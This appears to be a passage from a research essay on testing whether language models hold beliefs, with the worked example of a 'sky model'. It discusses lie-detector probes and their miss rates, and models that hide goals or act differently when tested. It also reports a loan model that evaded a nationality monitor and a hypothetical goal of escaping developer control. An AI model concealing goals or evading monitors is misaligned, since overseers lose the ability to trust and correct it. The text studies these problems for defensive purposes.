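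A model's answers about itself can be consistent without being accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' self-descriptions were stable, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, but they described other models about as well as the models that gave them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The answers were again reliable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain this, since they correlated at 0.51 with AI judges' ratings. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own state were associated with their ratings of the user's state almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant". Asking the sky model the same direct question a thousand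 times would likewise show little more than that its answer is stable.

The best controls are those where researchers built in the answer. Luo and colleagues wrote the invented grammar that their networks learned, so they knew which strings were two ways of writing the same symbol. Before fine-tuning, the network's internal states for such pairs had a similarity close to 1. They also measured the similarity for strings that stood for different symbols, which gave them the bottom of the scale and let them tell a small drop from a complete loss. A probe reading for "the sky is green" needs the same kind of scale, with readings for claims the model surely accepts at one end and claims it surely rejects at the other.

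Controls for belief in ordinary language models are less certain, because someone has to decide what the control model believes. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of a test in which a user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon. The designers could label a wrong answer as deceptive if the model normally got the question right. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. A detector that correctly classified these responses as not deceptive would have been marked wrong.

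A probe's threshold also needs checking. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a published probe reported to catch at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary answers. They found an apparent discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies. Researchers should also keep at least one measure out of training, to avoid the problem Sutradhar and Roger created by rewarding what they measured.

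Once the measures work on controls, researchers can write down which contexts they expect to go together, then vary the contexts in the ways Friedman and Duede propose. They should try not to create the belief they are looking for. Cooney and his coauthors suggest that starting a model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its beliefs, whereas starting it with part of the answer may.

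If the results still conflict, the next step is to look for a common cause. The method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asks whether one hidden number predicts many answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, provide a related test of whether the number a model reports could be the belief it acts on. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate context asked them to choose an action. If a is the action, θ is whether the patient really has the condition, and p is the reported probability, then a report of the model's real belief should satisfy

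a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that once we know p, the action gives no further information about the patient.

Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 100 patients and orders treatment for half of them. If the treated patients are sick far more often than the others, the model's actions reflect information that its reports omit. Yamin and colleagues measured this by predicting the true state θ from the reported probability p alone, and then from p and the action a together. They found that models' actions contained extra information, though only a little in the strongest models.

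Their second condition is that as the reported probability of sickness rises, the model's choices shift consistently toward the actions that are better if the patient is sick. They prove that if a model fails either condition, no agent in a broad class of roughly rational agents could hold the reported belief and act as the model did. They don't need to assume what the model wants, which avoids one of the main difficulties in interpreting the sky model. But a pass is weaker evidence. An agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random satisfies the first condition. Passing both shows only that the report could be the real belief, so a model that suppresses a belief in every task might pass.

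For the sky model, researchers could apply the test to several hundred trained and untrained claims. If the model reports high confidence in false claims but bets against them, its bets will help predict which claims are true, which would show that its reports don't express the beliefs behind its bets. An editing test could then show whether the same internal state guides both the bets and the denials.

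Only after these steps should researchers choose how to report the case. There are four options:

- **A verdict** is appropriate when the validated measures agree, or when a known fault explains the one that doesn't. The models that learned the false cake temperature from varied documents come close to a verdict of revision.
- **A profile by context** is better when the answers are stable within each kind of situation but differ between them. The gravity model, which used a false law to solve problems but rejected it when asked to find errors, is an example.
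- **"Not enough evidence"** is the right report when a test that nobody has run could change the conclusion. Sutradhar and Roger take this position on prompts about a model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. They can't tell from behavior whether the model believes such a claim or is going along with it, so they don't claim belief.
- **"No fact"** requires an argument that no further test could settle the question.

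Researchers can already give a profile of the sky model, because its answers differ depending on whether the sky's color is the topic. The Bayesian calculation supports "not enough evidence" as the verdict on whether the model's direct answer suppresses a belief. Researchers still have to check the probe for a reversal, edit the "blue" state and remove the model's reason to say "green".

### What would justify saying that there is no fact

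If two descriptions fit a model's behavior equally well, that isn't enough to show that there is no fact about which is correct. Yamin and colleagues assume that what an agent wants depends on its action and the patient's true condition, but not directly on the patient's record. Without this assumption, we could explain any behavior by saying that the agent has no beliefs about disease and simply wants to treat patients whose records look a certain way. They say that no observation could distinguish such an agent from one with beliefs, so they choose to treat the predictive information as belief. If there were no fact whenever two descriptions fit the behavior equally well, nobody would ever have a determinate belief.

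A convincing case for "no fact" about the sky model would have to meet four stricter conditions. The two descriptions would have to conflict, as "it is lying" and "it is sincere" do, and not be the same claim in different words. They would have to predict the same behavior in every situation the model could meet, including new evidence and changed incentives, and not just in the tests researchers happened to run. Nothing in the network's internals could favor either description, as in the earlier toy model when the network stores only the sum of belief and trained pressure. And neither description could be simpler in a way that we would normally count as a reason to accept it.

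Researchers would also have to show that their methods could have found a difference. Suppose the same probes, edits and behavioral tests can correctly tell a model built to suppress a belief from one that has revised it, but can't determine which description fits the sky model. That would be some evidence that the two descriptions don't differ in this case. Without such controls, the methods may just be too weak to detect a difference.

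Finally, the tie would have to remain once the context, the entity and the meaning of "believes" are fixed, since two researchers who mean different things may both be right. None of the fine-tuned models described so far meets all these conditions.

In Bayesian terms, suppression and revision would be completely tied if every possible test result were equally probable under both hypotheses. Their relative odds would then never change. But the odds also stay the same when researchers keep running tests that can't distinguish the two hypotheses, so unchanged odds are a reason to look for a better test before concluding that none exists.

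### When the verdict matters

Many practical problems don't depend on whether a model holds a belief. Smith and colleagues give the example of chatbots that flatter users and may reinforce their delusions. Developers can measure flattery in the replies and train against it, whatever the model believes. In another example, a model was trained to assess loan applications with rewards that favored some nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might only have had a reflex to write harsher summaries. Either way, the applicants lose their loans and the developer has to remove the bias.

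The verdict matters more when a model's behavior in tests is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. A model that knows it is being tested and hides a goal may behave well until it has a reason not to. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that won't recur. Evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. Someone who concludes that the sky model has a reflex would expect it to keep ordering blue paint, while someone who suspects concealment would worry about what it does when its cover story requires green.

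They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to misbehavior in general and not specifically to lying, because auditors can combine a moderate signal with other evidence. Testing this only requires building models that secretly do something harmful. The strong hope is that a detector would support confident claims about what a model believes, even if the model is dishonest. Testing this requires proving that the models hold the beliefs they deny, so a team has to decide between suppression, revision and reflex.

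Both hopes have merit. Developers ultimately need to prevent harm, and Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them honestly. A perfect lie detector would miss such a model. But they also think the most dangerous models may need to know about their goal in many contexts to pursue it consistently without being caught. A reliable way of reading beliefs would be most valuable against those models. They consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods and the weak hope more plausible.

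They also sketch what it would take to justify a claim such as "there is less than a 5 percent probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape its developers' control". Nobody can check this directly, so they use what they call a structured argument, which breaks the claim into smaller claims, pieces of evidence and assumptions. One team builds models that lie, a second team tries to catch them, and the results give an estimate of how often the detector misses a lie. The argument then has to show that this estimate holds for the real model.

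A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model holds the belief and denies it, m the share of lies that the detector misses, and f the share of honest denials that it wrongly flags. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability that the model is lying is

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Cooney and colleagues' best probe on GLM 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. If the error rates m and f are both 0.09 and the starting probability of hiding, π, is 50 percent, the probability of hiding is still 9 percent after the probe finds no lie, which is too high. If π is 10 percent, the probability falls to 1 percent, but mostly because it started low. On the organisms trained to hide a belief, their own probe scored only 0.65. If both error rates are 0.35, finding no lie lowers a starting probability of 10 percent only to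 about 6 percent.

The transfer from test models to the real one is harder to quantify, and Cooney and colleagues identify several gaps. The first team can include only lies that it can verify, which is the circularity described earlier. A capable model might also recognize that researchers are evaluating a detector and lie more obviously than it would later. The team could try to counter this by training its models against the detector. But it has far less computing power and data than the company that trained the real model, so the lies in the test may still be easier to catch than those that ordinary training produces.

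The argument also assumes that the model either believes it has the goal or doesn't. Suppose the model pursues the goal when it has access to a company's computers, but sincerely denies having the goal in conversation and can't use that fact when reasoning about itself. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between belief, so the claim that the model probably doesn't believe it has the goal could be true while the model remained dangerous. A profile of the model by context would have included what it does with the computers.
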